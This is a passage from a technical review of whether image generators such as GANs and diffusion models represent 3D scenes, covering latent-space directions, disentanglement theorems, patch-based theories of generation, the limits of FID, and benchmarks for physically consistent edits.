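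StyleGAN's depth maps differed from the reference network's by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.124 for the best of the other depth estimators. This comparison favours StyleGAN, because the same reference network had guided the search for d. Two other results are more informative. The maps barely changed when a separate edit relit the room, and multiplying the albedo map by the shading map roughly reproduced the picture, as it should, even though the two offsets came from independent searches. As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture, and found none. This rules out the possibility that an offset can make the generator compute anything at all, but a swap moves content across the frame. Recolouring objects by an arbitrary rule would have been a closer control because, like producing a depth map, it leaves every object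 in place.

### Diffusion models and the U-Net's bottleneck

A diffusion model has no such short code. Its starting noise is as large as the latent it will produce, and this noise space is not low-dimensional, unlike a GAN's code (*Be Tangential to Manifold*, 2025). Moving the noise in a straight line tends to change the picture in odd ways. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) therefore looked at the activations in the U-Net's bottleneck, where its grid is smallest, and called them h-space.

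They found directions by training an offset Δh until the picture matched a text description of the desired change, as judged by CLIP, a network that scores how well pictures and texts match. During the early denoising steps, the edit is

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀(h + Δh) + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂(h)

Here x̂₀ is the estimate of the finished picture and ε̂ is the estimate of the noise. Only x̂₀ uses the edited activations. If both used them, the changes would nearly cancel, because a larger noise estimate lowers the first term by almost as much as it raises the second. Leaving ε̂ unedited may not be essential, since *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) obtained very similar edits by changing both and scaling up the offset.

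Kwon and colleagues report that the same Δh has the same effect on different pictures, that doubling it strengthens the effect accordingly, and that it works across denoising steps. A reusable factor should have these properties, but Kwon and colleagues tested networks that each drew only one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) adds that h-space vectors sampled directly, rather than trained for a particular edit, are noisy and inconsistent.

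The bottleneck also holds too many numbers to be a short code. *CASL* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes a typical U-Net for 256 × 256 face images. By its specifications, the bottleneck has 8 × 8 positions with 512 activations each. That is 32,768 numbers, one-sixth as many as in the image, and the shortcut connections carry more information around the bottleneck. Even if h-space has clean directions, the network has not reduced a face to a few quantities there.

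Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found directions without labels or text. They calculated how a small change v in the noisy picture x changes the bottleneck activations h:

change in h = J · v, where J contains the derivatives of h with respect to x

They then picked the v of length 1 that changes h the most, then the one at right angles to it that changes h the most, and so on. They could edit the result by moving the noisy picture along one of these directions at a single step. Edits at the noisiest step changed broad properties such as age or species, while edits 40 per cent of the way through denoising changed details such as facial expression.

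The side effects of an edit depended on the training pictures. One edit that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the rarity of bearded women in the data. In Stable Diffusion, some edits caused abrupt jumps. The directions are also local, meaning each picture has its own set. Park and colleagues could transfer them between pictures at the noisiest step, but the results were less satisfactory at later steps. A factor whose direction differs in every picture is not reusable in the simple sense Kwon and colleagues describe.

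*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that different artists' styles form separate clusters in h-space at every noise level examined, though an artist's style is a property of the picture, not the scene. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) uses Kwon and colleagues' method to transfer disentangled controls to diffusion features.

### A learned word for the viewpoint

Viewpoint is a stricter test than age or style because geometry determines exactly how a picture must change when the camera moves. In *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023) tried to control viewpoint in Stable Diffusion through the prompt. Their method, ViewNeTI, trains a small network to turn a camera position into a vector of 768 numbers, which takes the place of a word in the prompt. Training adjusts only this network, leaving Stable Diffusion's weights fixed, until the prompt makes Stable Diffusion reproduce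 photographs taken from known positions.

With six photographs of one scene, the method produced good views from new positions between those of the photographs. For positions outside that range, it drew the right object from the wrong angle. The learned word also did not work for other scenes. Burgess and colleagues therefore trained on 88 scenes at once, with one word for each scene and one for each viewpoint, shared across scenes. The viewpoint words could then change the viewing angle of objects outside those scenes, such as a brown teddy bear, but they also gave the objects backgrounds like those in the training photographs.

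Burgess and colleagues call this a "proof by construction". They argue that six photographs are too few to teach a network about viewpoint, so the small network must have found a control that Stable Diffusion already had. This is plausible, and the teddy bear supports it better than the single scene does, because filling small gaps between known views requires little geometry. But the small network has 140,000 parameters and produces a different vector for each U-Net layer and denoising step, so the "word" is a large set of adjustments. The small network's failure on views outside the known range is also hard to interpret, because it may not have learned which vectors represent them.

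Geometric accuracy was also limited. Given one photograph of a new scene, ViewNeTI beat four other methods on perceptual similarity (0.378 against 0.421 for the next best, where lower is better). On a pixel-by-pixel comparison, where higher is better, it scored 10.9 and the best method scored 16.5. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge errors in the objects' exact pose. The results suggest that Stable Diffusion can vary viewpoint partly independently of content, but not that it applies the exact rule.

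### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, since all their layers are the same size, and Park and colleagues left open whether these networks have anything like h-space. The clearest candidates so far are on the text side: the features for "left" and "right" that Mazur and colleagues found, and the position components in the word vectors that Wang, Fan and Pan edited. The "left" and "right" features work for different objects, the kind of reuse the third criterion requires. But both candidates control only where things appear on a flat canvas, not viewpoint, distance or light.

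Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing in the Right Space*, studied compression instead of semantic directions. They trained 86 autoencoders in three families and then trained diffusion transformers on the resulting latents. Within a family, the autoencoders rebuilt pictures about equally well, but the transformers trained on them differed in the quality of the pictures they generated. The best predictor of quality, with a correlation of 0.87 in the main comparison, was a measure of how ambiguous the training task is. For pictures of one category, it is

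(π/2) · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …)

where each λ is the variance of the latents along one of their main directions. Two directions with variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2. Variances of 1.96 and 0.04 have the same total but give 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. A latent space is therefore easier to learn if the pictures in a category vary mainly along a few directions.

These directions need not correspond to scene factors. The measure depends only on the sizes of the variances, so rotating the axes to mix all the factors together would not change it. Zhong and colleagues also measured whether rotating or enlarging a picture has the matching effect on its latent, and this measure was the worst predictor of the quality of generated pictures.

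### Why pictures alone do not determine the factors

The best-known theorem about disentanglement also relies on rotated axes. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can recover separate factors from pictures alone without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that if z consists of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has the same probability distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor in z.

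The argument is easiest to follow with two factors. Let u be the sun's height and v its distance, both as deviations from the average in units of one standard deviation, and suppose that they are independent and follow normal distributions. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and flip one of them:

u′ = (u + v)/√2
v′ = (u − v)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because the new variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so the pair (u′, v′) has the same distribution as (u, v).

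Two generators can produce the same pictures equally often from different coordinates. One draws a picture from u and v. The other receives u′ and v′, computes u = (u′ + v′)/√2 and v = (u′ − v′)/√2, and then draws as the first does. In the first generator, raising one coordinate lifts the sun and changes nothing else. In the second, raising u′ by 1 lifts the sun by 0.71 and also moves it 0.71 farther away. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which generator made them. If its code separates the factors of one generator, it must mix those of the other. Even unlimited data would not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

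Locatello and colleagues note that learners may still succeed despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. They found little sign of this in practice when they trained more than 12,000 small models on seven collections of simple pictures, using six methods designed to separate factors. They could not identify the well-separated models without knowing the true factors, and the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

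Large image generators also learn from captions. Phrases such as "seen from above" or "at sunset" partly label viewpoint and lighting, so the theorem does not rule out separating these factors. Captions rarely give distances, so they help less with depth. A bias towards simple functions might also favour the true factors.

Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, worked out conditions under which a diffusion model does separate two factors, which they call content and style. Content might be the shape of a digit and style its background colour. Their main conditions are these:

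- The model receives the style as an input during training.
- Content and style are statistically independent.
- A picture without noise determines both its content and its style.
- The rest of the information about the picture passes through a bottleneck with just enough capacity for the content.

The last condition does most of the work. Since the model already receives the style, any capacity that the bottleneck spends on style is wasted, and there is none to spare. Training enforces this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

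loss = denoising error + γ · max(0, I − ρ)

Here, I is the amount of information the bottleneck carries about the picture, ρ is the permitted amount, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Under these conditions and some smoothness requirements, the proof shows that the bottleneck contains almost no information about style.

Even then, the model may change a picture's content when someone edits its style. The edited pictures will look right as a group, but a particular 3 could become an 8. Wang, Mirza and colleagues avoid this by adding training examples that show the same content in different styles, or by assuming that content and style occupy separate linear parts of the data. In an experiment on colouring handwritten digits, a model without extra regularisation copied its input. When they also trained the model to denoise pictures from the style alone, it learned to change the colour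 and keep the shape.

Ordinary image generators do not meet these conditions. Their training data does not specify the exact viewpoint or lighting of each photograph, and neither is independent of content, as in the example of sports cars on open roads. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a generator might still separate its factors without meeting them.

### Directions without factors, and factors without directions

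A semantic direction can exist without a corresponding factor. Imagine a face generator that has separate internal switches for grey hair, wrinkles and glasses, but nothing that represents a person's age. A classifier trained on photographs gives high age scores to faces with all three features. The method of Shen and colleagues would then find a direction that turns on all three switches, and the faces would appear to age. That direction would reflect only which features tend to occur together in the photographs. Age in a photograph may be nothing more than a set of features that occur together. Viewpoint is more than that, because a camera movement determines where every visible point must go, even in combinations of objects that no training picture shows.

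A network can also model scenes correctly without separating the factors. The network that stores a = l1 + h1 and b = l1 − h1 gets every shadow right. A search for directions would still succeed, since raising a and lowering b by the same amount lifts the sun and changes nothing else. The search would fail if the network stored the sun's position as its straight-line distance r from the pole's top and its angle θ above the horizontal, because the direction that lifts the sun would then change from one scene to the next. With l1 = 4 and h1 = 2, r is 4.5 and θ is 27 degrees. Lifting the sun to h1 = 4 raises them by about 1.2 and 18 degrees, while lifting it by another 2 raises them by about 1.6 and 11 degrees.

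The local directions that Park and colleagues found could therefore come from either a curved code for real factors or a patchwork of correlations. Arguably, r and θ are also separate factors. For the real sun, only the angle matters, so θ would be the better choice. A network that used θ would count as entangled in a test for height and distance, even though it had found a shorter description of the same scenes.

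## Does fitting the distribution of photographs require modelling the 3D world?

One argument that image generators must model scenes needs no probes or interventions. It has four premises:

1. Photographs are projections of three-dimensional scenes.
2. Projection makes the parts of a picture depend on one another, and a good enough model of the distribution of photographs must reproduce these dependencies.
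3. The cheapest way to reproduce them is to represent the scene.
4. Training finds cheap solutions.

The distribution of photographs assigns a probability to every possible picture. Among pictures of the sun and the pole with l1 = 4, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, any picture whose shadow is not 2 long has probability zero. A generator that matched the distribution would never draw a shadow of any other length, and it is hard to see how it could always get the length right without representing the sun and the pole.

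The opening premise is true of photographs, though training sets also contain drawings, diagrams and edited pictures. The rest of the argument is less certain and applies only to generators that fit the distribution of photographs closely enough.

### One picture, many scenes

Since a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away, photographs alone cannot reveal sizes in metres. They can also leave shape uncertain, which vision researchers call the bas-relief ambiguity. The brightness of a matt surface is

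brightness = albedo × (n · s)

where n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the surface, and s points towards the light and is longer for stronger light. Suppose a distant camera faces a carving, and one part of the carving slopes at 45 degrees, so that n = (−0.71, 0.71). The first number is the sideways component and the second is the component towards the camera. With s = (−1, 2) and an albedo of 0.4, the brightness is 0.4 × 2.12 = 0.85.

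Flattening the carving to half its relief changes n to (−0.45, 0.89), and halving the light's component towards the camera changes s to (−1, 1). The product n · s falls to 1.34, but an albedo of 0.63 brings the brightness back to about 0.85. The same adjustment works at every point of the carving, and the edges of the shadows do not move. A deep carving and a shallow one can therefore produce identical photographs.

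Photographs from many angles help a learner model 3D shape only if it prefers simple explanations. One could explain a set of portraits by supposing that every head was flattened towards the camera that photographed it. The same head would then need a different shape for each viewpoint, so one fixed shape is a simpler explanation.

This ambiguity is not a serious objection by itself, because a network that represented every scene at half its relief would still have a model of scenes, though a distorted one. A bigger difficulty is that matching the distribution does not determine the internal code, as rotating the axes showed for independent factors. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, use a more general result that covers scene variables with any distribution. The variables can be converted into independent, normally distributed ones, rotated, and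 converted back. The resulting mixtures fit the pictures equally well, so the argument depends on its claims about the resources each code requires.

### When the cheapest solution recovers the scene

Storing a rule takes less space than storing every case only when there are enough cases. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove something similar about representations. In their setting, an invertible function produces the data x from hidden variables z, and every variable is a bit equal to 1 or −1. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product. For example, 3z₁ − z₂ has degree 1, and z₁z₂z₃ + z₁ has degree 3. They measure the complexity of a network that computes its answer in stages by adding up the stages' degrees.

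If the network has only one task, computing the hidden variables as an intermediate step never reduces its complexity. With many tasks, it can reduce the total because the tasks share the representation. For 20 hidden bits, the representation adds at most 20² = 400 to the complexity, so if it saves 2 on each task, it reduces the total once there are more than 200 tasks.

This does not favour the true variables over a scrambled version of them. If every possible task is equally likely, all scrambled versions are equally complex on average. The main theorem therefore assumes that tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables come up more often. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers every hidden variable, though possibly in a different order and with flipped signs.

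Image generators do not clearly meet the theorem's assumptions:

- An invertible function must connect scenes and data. Projection is not invertible, because a picture does not determine sizes or the far sides of objects. One could count only what the picture does determine as hidden variables, but the theorem would then cover less than the scene.
- Some tasks must ask directly for a single hidden variable. They can be extremely rare, and Zhang, Chen and Chen suspect that in many settings they are unnecessary.
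- Training must find the solution with the lowest degree, and the architecture must suit that measure of cost. For some unsuitable architectures, they prove that the cheapest solution scrambles the variables.
- There must be many tasks. A diffusion model has a single loss, although one could treat each noise level and each part of the picture as a separate task.

Zhang, Chen and Chen also warn that reconstructing the input is often a poor way to learn a representation, because a model can do it by copying. Filling in hidden parts of a picture is probably better. Denoising resembles copying when the noise is light and filling in when it is heavy. If they are right, a generator should learn to represent scenes mainly from the steps with heavy noise, which are also the steps at which it settles the layout.

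### New pictures from old patches

Whether training finds such solutions in practice is a separate question, and the lowest possible loss is not what one should hope for. On a finite set of training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on, the estimate with the smallest error is a weighted average of those pictures,

x̂₀ = W₁·x₁ + W₂·x₂ + …, with Wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − √aₜ·xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ)))

Suppose there are two training pictures, at squared distances of 1 and 5 from the noisy one. When aₜ is 0.5, their weights are 98 and 2 per cent. When aₜ is 0.9, the nearer picture gets practically all the weight. Sampling therefore ends at a copy of a training picture. A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would be a kind of lookup table. Generators produce new pictures only because they fall short of that minimum, so whether they need to model the 3D world depends on how they fall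 short.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, answered this for small networks without attention. Because these networks are convolutional, the output at each pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it, and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, except near the edges of the picture. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best possible estimate under these two restrictions. It has the same form as the formula above, but it compares patches instead of whole pictures, and each pixel moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that best match its surroundings. The result is a mosaic, because different parts of the new picture can follow patches from different training pictures.

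Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A learner that works from patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

The theory needs no trained network to produce a picture, although Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the patch size at each noise level to match the networks. They gave the theory and the trained networks the same starting noise. On digits, clothing, faces and small photographs of objects, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 would mean that the theory predicted every pixel exactly. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. The patches start large but are less than about 5 pixels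 wide in the last part of sampling, so distant parts of the picture can each turn into a leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has.

Nothing in a patch mosaic represents a scene, so new and fairly plausible pictures are not evidence of a scene model, at least when they are small and show single objects.

*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves a related theorem. If a convolutional network's output at each pixel depends on a patch of a given size, then the pictures it generates depend only on the distribution of patches of that size. Suppose the patches are too small to contain any two of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow. Then a training set with correct shadows and one with shuffled shadows could have the same distribution of patches, and the generator would produce the same pictures after training on either.

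Levine and Weiss argue that locality alone does not explain what networks generate. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces. The usual version, which shrinks the grid three times, drew new faces. A version with a fourth shrinking stage, which widens the area that each output depends on, mostly copied its training pictures. A version with only two stages drew distorted faces, and one with fewer activations per position drew blurred faces. What a network learns therefore depends on how its architecture and the data fit together.

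### How far the patch theory covers attention

Most large generators use attention, which breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory, unchanged, on a U-Net with attention and got a median r² of 0.77 on 100 pictures, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training pictures. In the most common case, the network's picture looked like the patch mosaic with part of it formed into a coherent object.

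A later comparison makes the 0.77 less impressive. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, measured how well several methods predicted the pictures of one trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs:

| Method | r² |
|---|---|
| Copying formula | −0.14 |
| Patches taken from the same location | 0.58 |
| Patches taken from any location | 0.66 |
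| Linear filter | 0.72 |
| Patch method tuned to imitate a trained network | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 |

The linear filter uses only the average picture and the covariances between pixels, yet it beat both versions of Kamb and Ganguli's theory. An r² of about 0.7 may therefore reflect little more than the broad arrangement of light and colour. Even the tuned patch method produced pictures without global coherence. The tests also used only pictures that mostly show a single subject.

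The score of 0.93 means that two separately trained networks turned the same noise into nearly the same picture, which suggests that training has a consistent bias. Niedoba and colleagues report that earlier researchers found such agreement even between networks trained on different parts of a dataset. Patches capture only some of this shared bias. The rest could include scene structure, but pixel-by-pixel comparisons cannot show whether it does.

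Diffusion transformers can do much of their work locally, but not all of it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, took two trained transformers and limited each image position's attention to its neighbours. At most noise levels, the network's estimate hardly changed. It changed a lot in one range of noise levels, and in that same range the prompt or category label also had its largest effect. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this range is close to pure noise. (The limit on attention was not strict, since information can still travel across the picture over several layers.)

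*Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) reports that limiting every attention layer in one of Peebles and Xie's transformers to a sliding window raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of the difference between generated and real pictures, from 2.27 to 53.9. Yet before this change, 15 of the network's 28 layers already directed more than half of their attention to nearby positions. Training seems to encourage such local attention. An, Wang and colleagues found in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) that attention in small transformers became more local as the number of training pictures grew from 10 to 100,000.

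The patch theory is thus a reasonable approximation for most of the denoising process, when a transformer fills in a picture whose content is already determined. It is least accurate at the noisy steps that determine the content, when a model of the scene would be most useful.

### Coarse rules and exact rules

The distribution argument also requires that generators fit photographs well enough to reproduce the dependencies between their parts. Han and colleagues tested this with pictures of the sun and the pole and with three other kinds of simple picture. Each kind followed a coarse rule and an exact one. They trained a separate small U-Net with attention for each kind, using 4,000 pictures of the sun and the pole and 2,000 of each other kind, all 32 × 32 pixels. They then generated 2,000 pictures of each kind and measured the shapes in them.

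| Picture | Coarse rule | Pictures that broke it | Exact rule | Fit to the exact rule (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow are on opposite sides | 1 | l1 × h2 = l2 × h1 | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles at different distances | The nearer one is longer | 0 | Lengths and distances are in exact proportion | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | Their sizes differ | 0 | One radius is √2 times the other | 0.57 |
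| Two squares, one above the other | The lower one is larger | 0 | Its sides are 1.5 times as long | 0.79 |

The R² values measure how closely the generated pictures follow a straight line when one side of the exact rule is plotted against the other. The training pictures scored nearly 1. The networks had clearly learned more than the coarse rules, which allow any shadow length on the correct side, but had not learned the exact rules.

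More training did not solve the problem. For the sun and the pole, R² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the training data to 0.85 after 400, then stayed there up to 4,000 passes. Ten times as many pictures, a resolution of 64 × 64 pixels, and transformers with up to 130 million parameters in place of the U-Net's 14 million brought no real improvement either. Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish exact pictures from approximate ones and used it to guide the sampling, but this raised R² only to 0.90 for the sun and the pole and to 0.67 for the circles. The classifier was right only 60 to 80 per cent of the time, so the difference is hard to learn even for a network trained to detect it.

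Part of the reason may be that training penalises small errors very little. A shadow that is one pixel wide and one pixel too long changes 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour picture, or 0.1 per cent. A shadow on the wrong side of an object changes many more.

Two details limit what the experiment shows. Between 25 and 42 per cent of the generated pictures had to be excluded, for example because an object was missing, so the networks were poor models of their training data in other ways too. The rule for the sun and the pole was also easier than it looks. According to the appendix, the sun in the training pictures was always twice as high above the ground as the top of the pole, so h1 equals h2. The shadow is therefore always as long as the sun's distance from the pole. The networks failed to learn even this simple rule, but learning it would not have shown that they could calculate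 a slope.

### A theorem about patches that cannot be compared

Han and colleagues also prove a theorem that they believe explains these failures. The theorem uses simplified pictures in which one patch contains a pattern with strength ζ, a second patch contains another pattern with strength 1 − ζ, and the other patches are unrelated to these two. The hidden rule is that the two strengths add up to 1. The network has two layers, with a separate group of neurons for each patch. If the patches have many more dimensions than each group has neurons, the average squared violation of the rule stays above a constant wherever training settles. In the simplest case, with one linear neuron per patch, the network breaks the rule on average, and its error also varies from picture to picture.

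The separate groups of neurons explain much of this result. Suppose the true strengths are 0.3 and 0.7, but noise makes them look like 0.4 and 0.7. A network that compared the patches would get two estimates of ζ, 0.4 from the first patch and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 from the second. It could average them and output 0.35 and 0.65, which add up to 1. A network that handles each patch separately can't combine the two estimates, so it might output 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 1.1.

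Han and colleagues conclude that the training objective is incompatible with exact rules. But the ideal estimate they calculate for these pictures satisfies the rule exactly. In the theorem, the network therefore fails to satisfy the rule because it cannot compare the two patches. The U-Nets and transformers in their experiments can compare distant parts of a picture, so the theorem does not explain why those networks failed.

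### A perfect FID with a broken rule

Generators can miss such rules and still score well on FID, one of the most common measures of image quality. To calculate it, researchers run real and generated pictures through a recognition network called Inception and record its activations. They then compare the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and it is 0 when the means and covariances are equal. Differences that change neither the means nor the covariances do not affect FID.

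Han and colleagues illustrate this with two features, x and y. In the real data, half the points are scattered around (1, 1) and half around (−1, −1), and within each cluster x and y are independent. The generator instead produces a single elongated cloud in which x and y are correlated throughout. Both sets have a mean of (0, 0), variances of 2 and a covariance of 1, so the FID between them is 0.

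A generator can even ignore a rule without affecting the score. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². Then x determines y, but their covariance is 0. A generator that sampled y independently of x, with a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of 0, would match the means and covariances and have an FID of 0, but it would break the rule in four out of nine cases.

In practice, FID uses about two thousand Inception activations, which respond to many properties of a picture, so a perfect score is much harder to get. But a low FID still does not show that shadows are the right length, especially if their exact length hardly affects the activations.

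### Perspective and shadows in finished pictures

A more direct test is to measure the geometry of generated pictures, as Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) did in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* with generators of that time, including SDXL and Kandinsky 3. They first trained a classifier on pixels to tell photographs from generated pictures. To try to exclude pictures with telltale textures or colours, they then tested only those that were hard for the classifier to classify or that it misclassified.

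They then trained three more classifiers without giving them the pictures themselves. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third a perspective field, which describes how each point is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points. The classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so geometry alone was often enough to identify a generated picture.

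Sarkar and colleagues conclude that these generators could not reliably reproduce projective geometry, though their subtitle adds "for now". The scores show that the geometry of generated pictures differed statistically from that of photographs, which is a slightly weaker claim. Generated rooms might have fewer straight lines or be seen from more conventional angles without breaking any law of perspective. Either way, the generators did not match the distribution of photographs, so the distribution argument gives little reason to think they had a scene model, though the mismatch does not show that they lacked one.

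Han and colleagues prompted somewhat newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux 1.1 Ultra and DALL·E 3, for scenes such as a toy lion in front of a mirror and a bottle half under water. None of the systems produced a plausible picture of either. The reflected lion faced the camera like the real one, and the water did not distort the bottle's shape. Han and colleagues generated five pictures for each prompt and hand-picked faulty ones to publish, so their examples show that these errors occurred but not how often. All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for the generators of late 2026.

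## Fourth criterion: edits stay consistent with the rest of the scene

Removing a lamp from a photograph should also remove its glow on the wall, its reflection in the window and the shadows it cast, but leave the wallpaper as it was. An edit that gets all of this right is a counterfactual edit, which shows how the same scene would have looked if one thing had been different. Researchers can test for this in finished pictures without access to the model's activations, so they can also test closed commercial systems.

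### Infer, change, predict

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided counterfactual reasoning into three steps, which Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, apply to pictures. A picture x depends on the variables someone might want to change, called its parents, and on everything else about the scene, called the exogenous noise ε. (This has nothing to do with the random static in a diffusion model.) A function g combines the two:

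x = g(ε, parents)

The three steps are:

1. Abduction: infer ε from the picture and its parents.
2. Action: give one parent a new value.
3. Prediction: compute the new picture from the same ε and the new parents.

Suppose a photograph shows the sun at l1 = 4 and h1 = 2, a pole of height h2 = 1, and a shadow whose tip is 2.5 from the pole, measured horizontally. On level ground the distance would be 2, so the ground must slope down away from the pole. If it drops by s for every unit of distance, the sun's ray meets it at

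l2 = h2 / (h1/l1 − s)

In the abduction step, solving 2.5 = 1 / (0.5 − s) gives a slope of s = 0.1. The action step raises the sun to h1 = 4. The prediction step keeps the same slope and gives l2 = 1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11. An editor that skipped abduction and used the rule for level ground would draw l2 = 1. The clouds and the grain of the wood also belong to ε, so they should stay the same.

One photograph can allow several correct answers. If the sun is outside the frame, level ground with the sun at h1 = 1.6 explains the shadow of 2.5 as well as the slope does. If the sun then moves to the mirror-image position on the other side of the pole, the shadow is still 2.5 long on level ground, but on the slope it runs uphill and is only 1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67 long. Monteiro and colleagues make the general point that a picture usually determines only a probability distribution over hidden states,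 and therefore over counterfactuals.

### Scoring edits without the right answer

Usually no photograph exists of the scene as it would have been, so Monteiro and colleagues test three properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let f(x, p, p*) be the editor's version of picture x after its parents change from p to p*. Let d measure the difference between two pictures or two values, and let P be a program that measures the parents in a picture.

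| Property | Requirement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Changing nothing leaves the picture as it was | d(x, f(x, p, p)) |
| Reversibility | Making a change and undoing it restores the picture | d(x, f(f(x, p, p*), p*, p)) |
| Effectiveness | The changed variable takes its new value | d(P(f(x, p, p*)), p*) |

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model which always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Such a model scores poorly on effectiveness, but *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) says effectiveness is typically the hardest property to measure without bias, because P is often a trained network with errors of its own.

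The three properties hold in every causal model, including wrong ones. For example, an editor might raise the sun without changing the shadow. It could still leave the picture unchanged when no change is requested and undo its edits perfectly, and a program that locates the bright disc could confirm the sun's new height. Its edits would be sound counterfactuals for a world in which shadows do not depend on the sun. To catch the mistake, someone has to measure the shadow and know how long it should be.

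*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori et al., 2025) builds Pearl's steps into diffusion models. A sampler that adds no fresh noise can run backwards, from a picture to the starting noise that would produce it. For abduction, the method recovers this noise and uses a second network to compute a code for high-level features, such as those that make a face recognisable. It then changes a parent variable and runs the sampler forwards from the same noise and code.

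Rasal and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show a trade-off between making a requested edit and preserving the rest of the picture. They asked for a different digit in the same style. With moderate guidance, a classifier recognised the intended digit in 97.5 per cent of the edited pictures, and when no change was requested, the average pixel error was 0.0034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger guidance raised the accuracy to 99.9 per cent but also raised the error to 0.012. An earlier diffusion method kept the error at 0.0041, but only 17 per cent of its edits produced the intended digit.

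In photographs of faces, changing the smile sometimes also removed the person's hair or glasses. To reduce this, Rasal and colleagues gave the model labels for related attributes, such as baldness and hats. They also specified the causal graph, including that smiling opens the mouth, so the model did not have to learn which changes cause which. An ordinary editing model given only the request "make her smile" has to have learned these effects already.

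### Eight kinds of physical effect

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested this knowledge with 900 common edits, such as adding or removing an object, that have physical side effects. Annotators marked the regions where those effects should appear, such as a mirror or a patch of floor. GPT-5 drafted four or five yes-or-no questions for each edit, and people reviewed them. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then used these questions to judge the marked regions of each edited picture. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-5 as the judge.

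| Effect | GPT-Image-1.5 | Nano Banana Pro | Qwen-Image-Edit | FLUX.1 Kontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light propagation, such as shadows | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 55.0 |
| Effects of light sources | 73.2 | 70.6 | 61.2 | 57.4 |
| Reflection | 68.1 | 70.3 | 62.9 | 57.5 |
| Refraction | 62.3 | 57.0 | 55.3 | 36.4 |
| Deformation | 65.5 | 64.8 | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| Causality, such as the loss of a support | 58.5 | 58.7 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
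| Change of the whole scene, such as a new season | 74.4 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 48.8 |
| Local change, such as melting | 71.5 | 70.3 | 54.9 | 47.6 |

Overall, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 67.05 per cent, Nano Banana Pro 66.16 and FLUX.1 Kontext 48.93. These are percentages of questions, not edits, so a picture with a correct shadow and a missing reflection earns partial credit. The share of edits with no physical mistake may therefore be much lower than 67 per cent.

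Pu and colleagues also varied how much the prompt revealed about the expected result. The simplest version only requested the edit, the second added a brief physical reason, and the third described the result.

| Editor | Request only | With a reason | With the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 45.1 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
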